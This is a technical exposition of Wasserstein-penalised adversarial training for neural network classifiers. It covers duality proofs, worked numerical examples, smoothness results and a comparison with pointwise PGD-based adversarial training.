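# Wasserstein penalties in adversarial training: smoothness, generalisation guarantees and comparison with pointwise methods

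## Adversarial examples, pointwise adversarial training and the Wasserstein distance

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause mistakes. During training, a simulated attacker, called the adversary, changes each example to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the changed version. Usually the adversary may move every example by up to the same fixed distance. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces that limit with a penalty proportional to the total movement across the whole body of data, so the adversary may move some examples a long way and others hardly at all. The Wasserstein distance, a quantity from optimal transport, measures this total movement.

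The central question about this method is what it gains by penalising the adversary's perturbations instead of limiting them to a fixed radius. Sinha and colleagues offered a way to compute the worst perturbation reliably and a bound on the loss under attack for unseen data. Both depend on conditions that large neural networks may not meet, and most of the later argument is about those conditions.

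### Expected loss and training average

A supervised model learns from examples z = (x, y), where x is an input such as an image, stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) scores how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example. The aim of training is a small expected loss, which is the average of ℓ over the clean data distribution P₀, the unknown source of all the examples:

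E_P₀[ ℓ(θ; Z) ]

Since nobody knows P₀, developers work with a sample of n examples and the empirical distribution Pₙ, which gives each example weight 1/n. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the sample, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the average training loss. A model that has memorised its training set can have a training loss close to zero and a large gap. The adversarial generalisation gap is defined in the same way, using the loss on perturbed examples, and its size may differ from that of the ordinary gap. Staib and Jegelka's 2017 workshop paper, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, pointed out that adversarial training acts only on the training set, and that it was unclear how far the resulting robustness would extend to a test set.

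### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called such inputs adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images almost unreadable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none.

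To find the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues minimised c times the size of r plus the loss measured against that label, where c is a weight they then adjusted. This weight was already a penalty per unit of distance, although they applied it to one image at a time and used it to attack a trained model.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes matter so much. Their explanation needs only a linear model. Suppose the input has n numbers, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker may change each number by at most ε. The attacker can shift the model's output by εmn by moving each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift grows with n even if ε stays the same. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 (eight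 brightness steps out of 255) the output moves by about 96m.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to develop the fast gradient sign method, an attack on non-linear networks that takes little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One such step at ε = 0.25 caused a digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of test images. When they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, its error under this attack fell to 17.9%.

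*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) reports that newer language models that accept images inherit a vulnerability to adversarial examples from their image encoders, with severe failures at ε = 8/255.

### Pointwise adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single min-max problem. On a training set it reads

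min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ that causes the largest loss while its length ‖δ‖ is at most the pointwise radius ε. The outer minimum is the training. If the inner maximum is small for an example, no permitted perturbation of it causes a large loss, however an attacker searches for one. For images, ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, though one can also use Euclidean distance.

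For a neural network there is no formula for the inner maximum. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start at the clean input, or at a random point within distance ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Add a small amount α to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtract α from every one whose gradient is negative.
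4. If the result has left the permitted region, move it to the nearest point inside. With a limit on each pixel, this means clipping every change to lie between −ε and ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and if computing time allows, restart from other random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

The training algorithm then updates θ as usual, with the perturbed input in place of the clean one.

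PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but may be lower than at the worst perturbation. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

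The method has remained effective in practice, so any alternative to a fixed radius has to compete with its results. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

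### Couplings, transport cost and the Wasserstein distance

A fixed radius sets the same limit on the perturbation of every example, even though some examples lie much closer than others to the boundary between two classes. An adversary that acts on the whole distribution can make larger changes to the examples where they do the most damage. Limiting such an adversary requires a measure of the distance between two distributions.

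The Wasserstein distance is defined using a transport cost c(z, z₀) for moving a single example from z₀ to z. Here the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, ½‖x − x₀‖², if the label stays the same. If the label changes, the cost is infinite, so the adversary cannot change labels.

Next comes the question of which example goes where. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (Z, Z′) such that Z taken alone follows P and Z′ taken alone follows Q. One can read it as a shipping plan that lists how much weight travels between each pair of points, and the plan may split the weight of one point among several destinations. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

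W_c(P, Q) = inf over couplings M of E_M[ c(Z, Z′) ]

For example, an adversary might replace points at 1 and 2 on a line with points at 1.5 and 3, where each point has weight one half. If the transport cost is half the squared distance, moving 1 to 1.5 costs ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 and moving 2 to 3 costs ½ × 1² = 0.5, for an average of 0.3125. Moving 1 to 3 and 2 to 1.5 instead costs 2 and 0.125, for an average of 1.0625. Any plan that splits the weights has an average cost between these two, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3125.

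Many authors use the order-p version W_p, which averages the p-th power of the distance and then takes the p-th root. In the example, W₂ is √0.625, or about 0.79. In general, the half-squared cost gives W_c = ½W₂², so constants differ between papers. For example, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies W₂² by a weight λ, which corresponds to a weight of 2λ on W_c.

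The main older measure of difference between distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It fails here because the divergence of P from a reference distribution is infinite whenever P gives weight to a region where the reference has none, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the points 1 and 2 are each shifted by a thousandth, the divergence from the original pair is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is half a millionth. An adversary limited to a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence from Pₙ can therefore reweight the training images but cannot alter their pixels.

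A second difficulty concerns unseen data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, observed that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the training sample contains it with probability zero. A Wasserstein neighbourhood of suitable size contains the true distribution with high probability. Reweighting can still be useful, and Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse a hybrid in which the adversary first moves examples and then gives more weight to the hardest ones.

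### A hard budget or a price

With a distance in hand, there are two ways to hold the adversary back. One is a hard limit. The adversary may choose any distribution P whose distance from the data is at most a transport budget ρ:

min over θ of sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, Pₙ) ≤ ρ }

The permitted distributions form a Wasserstein ball around Pₙ. The budget ρ limits the average perturbation, so one example may move far if others move little. Birrell and Shen distinguish two uses of ρ: a budget that guards against sampling error can shrink to zero as the training set grows, while one that represents an attacker should stay fixed regardless of the amount of data.

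The alternative is to let the adversary go anywhere and charge a penalty weight γ for each unit of Wasserstein distance. This gives the penalised training problem:

min over θ of sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, Pₙ) }

A larger γ means a weaker adversary. Suppose, in the example with two points, that the loss at each point equals its position. Moving the points from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 3 raises the average loss from 1.5 to 2.25, a gain of 0.75. At γ = 2 the penalty for this move is 0.625, which is less than the gain. At γ = 3 the penalty is 0.9375, which is more than the gain, although a shorter move could still gain more than its penalty.

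Sinha and colleagues fixed the penalty γ rather than the budget ρ because the problem with a fixed budget is intractable for deep networks, whereas a duality theorem splits the penalised problem into a separate search for each training example. The drawback, as Staib and Jegelka noted, is that there is no closed formula for the γ that gives protection up to a particular ρ. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) likewise object in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed γ may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be even nearly optimal for the intended one.

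How easy the separate searches are depends on smoothness. A function is smooth here if its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The function z² has gradient 2z, so it is smooth with L = 2. The absolute value |z| is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and a ReLU has a similar kink. Exponential linear units are similar to ReLUs but have no kink, so Sinha and colleagues recommended them. The most important constant is L_zz, which bounds how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the input changes as the input moves. When γ exceeds L_zz, the subtracted penalty for moving the input curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so each search has a single peak.

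### From operations research to adversarial training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of plausible distributions, is much older than adversarial examples. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades, most work in the field defined the set of distributions by such moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets also include implausible ones, and in the 2010s researchers turned to neighbourhoods of the observed data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that when the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, as in portfolio selection, finding the worst case over a Wasserstein ball reduces to a finite convex problem that standard software can solve. The loss of a deep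 network does not generally have that form.

Two 2017 papers independently applied Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to neural networks. Staib and Jegelka kept a hard limit on the Wasserstein distance, divided the allowed perturbation among the training examples and adjusted each example's share during training. They also showed that pointwise adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein DRO. Sinha and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2018, replaced the limit with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, with a fixed weight. They claimed guarantees only for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness.

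Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that even this modest claim holds only for a weak adversary. For a real network L_zz is hard to bound and probably very large, and a γ above it penalises movement so heavily that the perturbed examples stay close to the clean ones. Adversarial training then differs little from ordinary training. By their account, the values of γ that allow larger perturbations are far below L_zz, where the search for the worst perturbation again has many local maxima and gradient ascent can stop at one that isn't the highest.

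## How a penalty on distributions becomes a penalty on each example

The penalised training problem requires a search over every distribution P, which may place any amount of weight anywhere in the input space. No computer could carry out that search directly. The duality theorem above replaces it with a separate search for each training example, and the average of the results exactly equals the value of the original search.

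### The robust surrogate

For a model with parameters θ and a clean example z₀, the robust surrogate is the largest loss the adversary can reach from z₀ after subtracting the price of the move:

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

Staying at z₀ costs nothing, so the surrogate is never smaller than the clean loss. The central identity says that for any clean distribution Q,

sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, Q) } = E_Q[ φ_γ(θ; Z) ]

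Q can be the unknown source P₀ or the training sample Pₙ. For the sample, the right-hand side is (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ), which has the same form as an ordinary training loss. Sinha and colleagues' training algorithm, WRM, minimises this average over θ at a fixed γ.

### Proof of the identity

One half of the proof shows that no distribution beats the average surrogate. Take any P and any coupling M of P and Q, with Z′ for the clean points and Z for the new ones. Then

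E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ E_M[c(Z, Z′)] = E_M[ ℓ(θ; Z) − γ c(Z, Z′) ]

In the bracket on the right, Z is one of the points to which Z′ could be moved. The surrogate φ_γ(θ; Z′) is the supremum over all such points, so it is at least as large as the bracket, and the bracket's average is at most E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)]. This bound holds for every plan, so it still holds when the cost of the plan is replaced by the Wasserstein distance, which is the infimum of the costs over all plans.

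The other half constructs a distribution that comes as close to the average surrogate as one likes. For each clean point z₀, choose a destination t(z₀) where the loss minus the price is within a small number η of φ_γ(θ; z₀). (If the surrogate is infinite, choose a destination where the difference is as large as desired.) Ship all the weight of z₀ there and call the result P_t. This plan costs E_Q[c(t(Z), Z)] on average, and the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed that. Therefore

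E_{P_t}[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P_t, Q) ≥ E_Q[ ℓ(θ; t(Z)) − γ c(t(Z), Z) ] ≥ E_Q[ φ_γ(θ; Z) ] − η

Since η can be as small as one likes, the two sides of the identity are equal.

The Wasserstein distance is a minimum over transport plans, so subtracting it gives a maximum over plans, which can be combined with the maximum over P. The only remaining constraint is that the plan start from Q, so the destination of each clean point can be optimised separately. Under a hard budget, all the points would share one limit, so the best destination for each would depend on the others.

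### Where continuity and measurability enter

The proof is complete for n training examples, since it involves only n destinations and an average of n numbers. A continuous distribution such as P₀ raises two difficulties. First, the surrogate is a supremum over uncountably many points, and such a function can be too irregular to have a well-defined average. Second, the destinations t(z₀), chosen separately at uncountably many points, must form a measurable function. Otherwise, moving each z₀ to t(z₀) does not define a distribution.

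Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss and the cost are continuous, and a standard theorem on measurable selection then removes both difficulties. The proof in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) requires only that the cost be lower semicontinuous and the loss upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. This covers the plain error count (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) as long as a point exactly on the decision boundary counts as a mistake.

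Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) proved in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the identity holds if and only if a condition they call the interchangeability principle is satisfied. Under this principle, averaging the best value at each clean point gives the same result as taking the best average over all plans that start from Q. They proved that this is true in Euclidean space for any measurable loss and cost. Their costs may be infinite, so the result also covers the case where the adversary cannot change labels.

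The identity holds whether or not the loss is smooth, so it applies to ReLU networks too, although the surrogate may be much harder to compute for them.

### The transport map and a worked example

When some point attains the supremum in the surrogate, the transport map sends the clean example to it:

T_γ(θ; z₀) = argmax over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

The worst distribution for the penalised problem then gives weight 1/n to each T_γ(θ; zᵢ). The transport budget that the adversary has spent is the average cost of these moves:

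ρ̂ₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(T_γ(θ; zᵢ), zᵢ)

This number is also the Wasserstein distance between the perturbed and clean samples. If a transport plan between them gave a smaller number, the penalised value would exceed the average surrogate, which the first half of the proof rules out.

A one-dimensional example shows all these quantities at once. Let the loss be z²/2, the cost (z − z₀)²/2 and the penalty weight γ = 3, with two equally weighted clean points at 1 and 2. From a clean point z₀ the adversary maximises

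z²/2 − 3(z − z₀)²/2

The derivative, z − 3(z − z₀), is zero at z = 1.5z₀. The second derivative is −2, so this is the maximum, and each point moves to 1.5 times its value. There the loss is 1.125z₀² and the penalty is 0.375z₀², so the surrogate is their difference, 0.75z₀².

These are the same moves as in the earlier example of the Wasserstein distance, where they cost 0.125 and 0.5, so the budget spent is ρ = 0.3125. The surrogates are 0.75 and 3, with an average of 1.875. The moves raise the average loss from 1.25 to (1.125 + 4.5)/2 = 2.8125, and adding the price back to the surrogate gives the same figure:

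3 × 0.3125 + 1.875 = 2.8125

No distribution within the same budget has a higher loss. By the identity, any P satisfies E_P[ℓ] − 3W_c(P, Pₙ) ≤ 1.875. If its distance from the clean sample is at most 0.3125, its expected loss is therefore at most 1.875 + 0.9375 = 2.8125. The adversary reaches this value when the transport cost for the point at 2 is four times that for the point at 1. Moving both points equally far at the same average transport cost would give a loss of about 2.75.

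The same calculation for any γ above 1 sends z₀ to γz₀/(γ − 1) and spends a budget of 1.25/(γ − 1)².

| γ | Point 1 moves to | Point 2 moves to | Budget spent | Average surrogate | Average loss after the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.078 | 1.5625 | 1.953 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.3125 | 1.875 | 2.8125 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3.75 | 11.25 |

### When the surrogate is infinite

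As γ falls towards 1, the moves grow without limit, and below 1 the surrogate is infinite. The coefficient of z² in the penalised loss is (1 − γ)/2, which is positive when γ is below 1, so the penalised loss grows without limit as z moves further away. With γ = 0.5 and z₀ = 1, the penalised loss is 50 − 20.25 = 29.75 at z = 10 and about 2,550 at z = 100. At γ = 1, the squares cancel and leave z·z₀ − z₀²/2, which is also unbounded for both points.

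In general, the threshold for γ is the limit, as z goes to infinity, of the rise in loss divided by the transport cost. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) call this limit the growth rate in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Here it is 1. For a loss of z⁴ with the same cost, it is infinite, so no γ is large enough and the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive budget.

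This problem rarely arises with image classifiers, because pixel values lie in a bounded range and a continuous loss therefore has a finite surrogate at every γ. A finite surrogate may still be hard to find if the penalised loss is not concave. In the example, the surrogate becomes infinite at the same γ at which the penalised loss stops being concave. For a loss of sin z, however, the surrogate is always finite, but the penalised loss is concave only when γ is at least 1.

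### From a price back to a budget

For a hard transport budget ρ > 0, the corresponding result is

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)] }

The maximum over distributions on the left equals the minimum over a single number, γ, on the right. This is called strong duality. Half of it follows from the argument used in the example, which shows that at any γ, the expected loss of a distribution within the budget is at most γρ plus the average surrogate. The harder half is to show that at the best γ, this bound equals the maximum expected loss.

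Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had proved this for a finite sample and losses made of concave pieces. In 2016 Blanchet and Murthy extended it to much more general losses and clean distributions, and Gao and Kleywegt did so independently a few days later. Blanchet and Murthy wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, where the clean distribution describes a random process over time. Gao and Kleywegt's proof constructs distributions whose expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the minimum on the right.

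The later proof by Zhang and colleagues is short. Let L(ρ) be the worst expected loss with budget ρ. L cannot fall as ρ grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. L is also concave. To see this, suppose P₁ fits budget ρ₁ and P₂ fits budget ρ₂. An equal mixture of P₁ and P₂ fits the average of the two budgets, because one can mix their shipping plans in the same way, and its expected loss is the average of their losses. So L at the average budget is at least the average of L(ρ₁) and L(ρ₂).

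An adversary penalised γ per unit of budget can choose how much to use, so the penalised value is the maximum of L(ρ) − γρ over all budgets ρ. On a graph of L, this is the height at which a line of slope γ, resting on top of the curve, meets the vertical axis. By the central identity, this height equals the average surrogate, so the line's height at ρ is γρ plus the average surrogate. No such line falls below the curve, and because L is concave, at least one touches it at each interior point. This gives the formula for L(ρ) as the minimum over γ of γρ plus the average surrogate.

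In the two-point example, L(ρ) = (√1.25 + √ρ)². Its slope at ρ = 0.3125 is 3, the penalty weight γ that produced that budget. At the same ρ, any other γ gives a bound above L(ρ). The bound, γρ plus the average surrogate, is 3.125 for γ = 2 and about 2.917 for γ = 4.

Blanchet and Murthy also linked the two problems by proving that if the best γ is positive and a worst-case distribution exists, that distribution uses the whole budget. If the best γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the weight to where the loss is highest.

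The formula can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give an example where all the clean data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Any positive budget lets the adversary move all the data slightly and reach a loss of 1, which matches the right-hand side of the formula. With no budget the loss is 0, but the right-hand side is still 1.

### What a fixed γ determines

Fixing γ fixes the price of movement, and how much the adversary then buys depends on the model. With half the squared distance as the cost, and as long as the destination is not at the edge of the permitted inputs, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero there. This gives

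∇_z ℓ(θ; T_γ(θ; z₀)) = γ (T_γ(θ; z₀) − z₀)

So each example moves a distance equal to the size of the loss's gradient at its destination, divided by γ. In the worked example, the gradient at 1.5 is 1.5, and dividing by γ = 3 gives the move of 0.5. If training makes the loss flatter, the gradients shrink and the adversary moves examples less, even though γ has not changed.

If the loss in the example is θz²/2, where θ is a model parameter, the budget used becomes 1.25θ²/(γ − θ)². At γ = 3, this is 0.05 for θ = 0.5, 0.3125 for θ = 1 and 5 for θ = 2, and the surrogate is infinite for θ of 3 or more. The strength of the adversary may therefore differ greatly between two models trained with the same γ, or between the start and end of one model's training.

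Gao and Kleywegt proved that, for a single model, raising γ never makes the adversary move an example further. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured the budget after training, by applying the transport map to the training set with the final parameters. They used this budget to set the perturbation radius for the methods they compared with WRM.

A fixed γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every budget, but the bound is exact only where the corresponding line touches L. In the example with γ = 3, the bound is 2.025 at ρ = 0.05, where the true value is 1.8, and 5.625 at ρ = 1.25, where the true value is 5.

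Someone who needs protection up to a particular ρ can train at several values of γ and measure the budget each time, or minimise over γ and θ together, as Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) do in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*. They showed that the search for γ can stay within a bounded interval. For the order-2 distance with squared Euclidean cost, the best γ is at most L/δ, where δ is the radius of the ball and L here is a Lipschitz constant of the loss, a limit on how fast the loss itself can change. Minimising jointly keeps ρ fixed throughout training, but γ may fall to values where the worst perturbation is hard to find. To handle this, Liu and colleagues replace the inner maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of an average of exponentials over possible perturbations.

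### Budgets that require splitting an example

In the two-point example, every positive budget corresponds to one γ and one destination for each point. This correspondence can fail when the penalised loss is not concave, because two destinations may be equally good.

Consider a classifier that gets two equally weighted examples right, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the transport cost of pushing an example over the decision boundary is 0.125 for the first example and 0.5 for the second. The adversary moves an example when the gain of 1 exceeds γ times this cost. When γ is above 8, it moves neither example. When γ is between 2 and 8, it moves only the first, and the average transport cost is 0.0625. When γ is below 2, it moves both, and the average is 0.3125. At γ = 8 and γ = 2, moving one of the examples is exactly as good as leaving it in place. But if the adversary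 sends each example to a single best destination, no value of γ gives an average of, say, 0.1875.

With that budget, an adversary that must move each example whole can cause an error rate of at most 50%. If it can split an example, it can move the first one and half the weight of the second, which uses the whole budget and raises the error rate to 75%. The duality formula also gives 75%, with the minimum at γ = 2. Blanchet and Murthy describe the split as a coin toss that decides whether the example moves.

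Gao and Kleywegt proved that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of n examples, there is one that splits at most one example, between two destinations. Splitting is unnecessary if the loss is concave, the permitted inputs form a convex set and the cost is convex. Blanchet and Murthy showed that splitting also does not occur when each example has a unique best destination at the best γ. For a smooth loss, a large enough γ guarantees that each example has a unique best destination.

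A worst-case distribution may also fail to exist. In an example from Gao and Kleywegt, all the clean data lie at 0, the transport cost is the distance moved, and the loss is max(0, z − a) for some positive a. An adversary with budget ρ can move a small fraction w of the probability mass to ρ/w, which gives an expected loss of ρ − aw. This loss approaches ρ as w shrinks but never reaches it.

For a large data set, splitting an example between several points hardly matters, but choosing which examples receive the budget matters a great deal. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, attacked trained image classifiers under an order-2 Wasserstein budget. They compared an existing attack, which moves each image whole to the one point it finds, with a version that collects several candidate points per image and then finds the best allocation of the budget. A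 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 46.7% under the existing attack and 31.4% under the new version. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.3%. The CIFAR-10 test used 10,000 images and the optimal plan splits at most one of them, so splitting can account for no more than a hundredth of a percentage point of the difference. Nearly all of it must come from the additional candidates and the better allocation of the budget.

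## Why the penalised loss is smooth and the pointwise adversarial loss is not

Gradient-based training changes the parameters θ in small steps and works best when each step changes the gradient of the training loss only a little. In adversarial training, that gradient also depends on where the adversary moves each example. If a tiny change in θ makes the worst perturbation jump, the gradient can jump too. When the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty γ prevents these jumps, but a fixed radius ε does not, even for a linear model.

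### The concavity threshold

Fix a clean example z₀ and let f(θ, z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) be the penalised loss, which the adversary maximises over z. If the loss has an L_zz-Lipschitz input gradient, it rises above any of its tangent planes by at most a quadratic:

ℓ(θ; z′) ≤ ℓ(θ; z) + ∇_zℓ(θ; z)·(z′ − z) + (L_zz/2)‖z′ − z‖²

A cost is 1-strongly convex if it rises above its own tangent planes by at least ½‖z′ − z‖². Half the squared Euclidean distance rises by exactly that amount. Multiplying the cost by γ and subtracting it from the loss gives

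f(θ, z′) ≤ f(θ, z) + ∇_z f(θ, z)·(z′ − z) − ((γ − L_zz)/2)‖z′ − z‖²

When γ exceeds L_zz, the last term makes f (γ − L_zz)-strongly concave, which means that the slope of f along any straight line falls by at least γ − L_zz per unit of distance. Only the curvature with respect to the input x matters, because the adversary cannot change labels.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. L_zz bounds both upward and downward curvature, but only upward curvature can make the penalised loss non-concave. For example, the loss −5z² has L_zz = 10, yet its penalised version is concave for any γ.

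The threshold also depends on how the cost is scaled. The squared distance ‖z − z₀‖² is 2-strongly convex, so with that cost γ only has to exceed L_zz/2. Sinha and colleagues stated their theory for 1-strongly convex costs but used ‖z − z₀‖² in their experiments, so one has to double their experimental values of γ to compare them with the values used here.

### The surrogate is smooth in the parameters

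The main lemma of Sinha and colleagues uses strong concavity in z to prove smoothness in θ. Besides L_zz, it needs three more Lipschitz constants. L_θθ bounds how fast the loss's parameter gradient changes with the parameters, L_θz bounds how fast that gradient changes with the input, and L_zθ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters. Suppose that γ > L_zz and that the permitted inputs form a closed convex set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let λ = γ − L_zz.

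The adversary then has exactly one best point, T_γ(θ; z₀). If two different points were both best, strong concavity would make their midpoint better by at least λ/8 times the squared distance between them.

This destination moves at a limited speed as θ changes. Let z₁ and z₂ be the best destinations under θ₁ and θ₂. Under θ₁, no permitted direction leads uphill from z₁. Switching to θ₂ changes the input gradient at z₁ by at most L_zθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, because the penalty does not involve θ. The slope from z₁ towards z₂ is therefore at most that large, and it falls by at least λ per unit of distance. It must still be non-negative on arrival at z₂, since otherwise a point just before z₂ would be better. So

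‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ (L_zθ/λ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Next comes the gradient of the surrogate. A change in θ alters the loss at the current destination and also shifts the destination, but the shift has no first-order effect because the destination is already the best one. This gives the envelope formula:

∇_θ φ_γ(θ; z₀) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; T_γ(θ; z₀))

The proof compares the surrogates at θ₁ and θ₂. The adversary facing θ₂ could have chosen z₁, so the surrogate rises by at least ℓ(θ₂; z₁) − ℓ(θ₁; z₁) from θ₁ to θ₂. The same argument with θ₁ and θ₂ swapped shows that it rises by at most ℓ(θ₂; z₂) − ℓ(θ₁; z₂). As θ₂ approaches θ₁, z₂ approaches z₁ and the two bounds agree to first order. A training algorithm can therefore find the perturbed example, hold it fixed and compute the parameter gradient there as if it were ordinary data.

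Finally, the change in this gradient has a part due to θ and a part due to the moving destination:

‖∇_θ φ_γ(θ₁; z₀) − ∇_θ φ_γ(θ₂; z₀)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_θz‖z₁ − z₂‖

Substituting the bound on ‖z₁ − z₂‖ shows that the surrogate is smooth in θ with constant

L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L_zz)

The second term can be large. In the earlier example with loss θz²/2, L_zz is θ. The clean loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature in θ, but the surrogate for a clean point at 1 has curvature γ²/(γ − θ)³. At γ = 3 this is 1.125 for θ = 1, 9 for θ = 2 and 72 for θ = 2.5. When γ is just above the threshold, the surrogate is still smooth, but its curvature is so large that gradient descent may need very small steps.

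### The kink in the pointwise loss

Now take the loss wx, with a single parameter w and a single input x. An adversary with radius ε moves x by +ε if w is positive and by −ε if w is negative, so the worst-case loss is

wx + ε|w|

Its slope in w is x − ε to the left of zero and x + ε to the right. The penalised adversary maximises wδ − γδ²/2 over the move δ. The best move is w/γ, and the surrogate is

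wx + w²/(2γ)

This function has slope x + w/γ and curvature 1/γ everywhere. The lemma also gives 1/γ, because here L_θθ and L_zz are 0 and the two mixed constants are 1. The following table uses x = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and γ = 2.

| w | Pointwise move | Pointwise slope | Penalised move | Penalised slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| −0.001 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.0005 | 0.1995 |
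| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.2005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The pointwise loss has its minimum at w = 0, but its slope is at least 0.3 in magnitude on either side, so gradient descent with a fixed step size will generally keep stepping back and forth across the minimum. The penalised loss has its minimum at w = −0.4, and its slope shrinks to zero as w approaches that point.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann et al., 2020) shows the same kink for the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the kink is sharper and is now the minimum, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers a large enough ε always puts the minimum at θ = 0. In experiments on neural networks, they found that larger ε led to sharper minima and to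 gradients that stayed large late in training.

At w = 0 in the linear example, every perturbation gives the same loss, so all of them are maximisers. Danskin's theorem, a standard result on the derivative of a maximum, covers this case. As *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states it, the rate of change of the maximum in a given direction is the largest of the rates at all the maximisers. If there is only one maximiser, the maximum has an ordinary gradient, given by the envelope formula.

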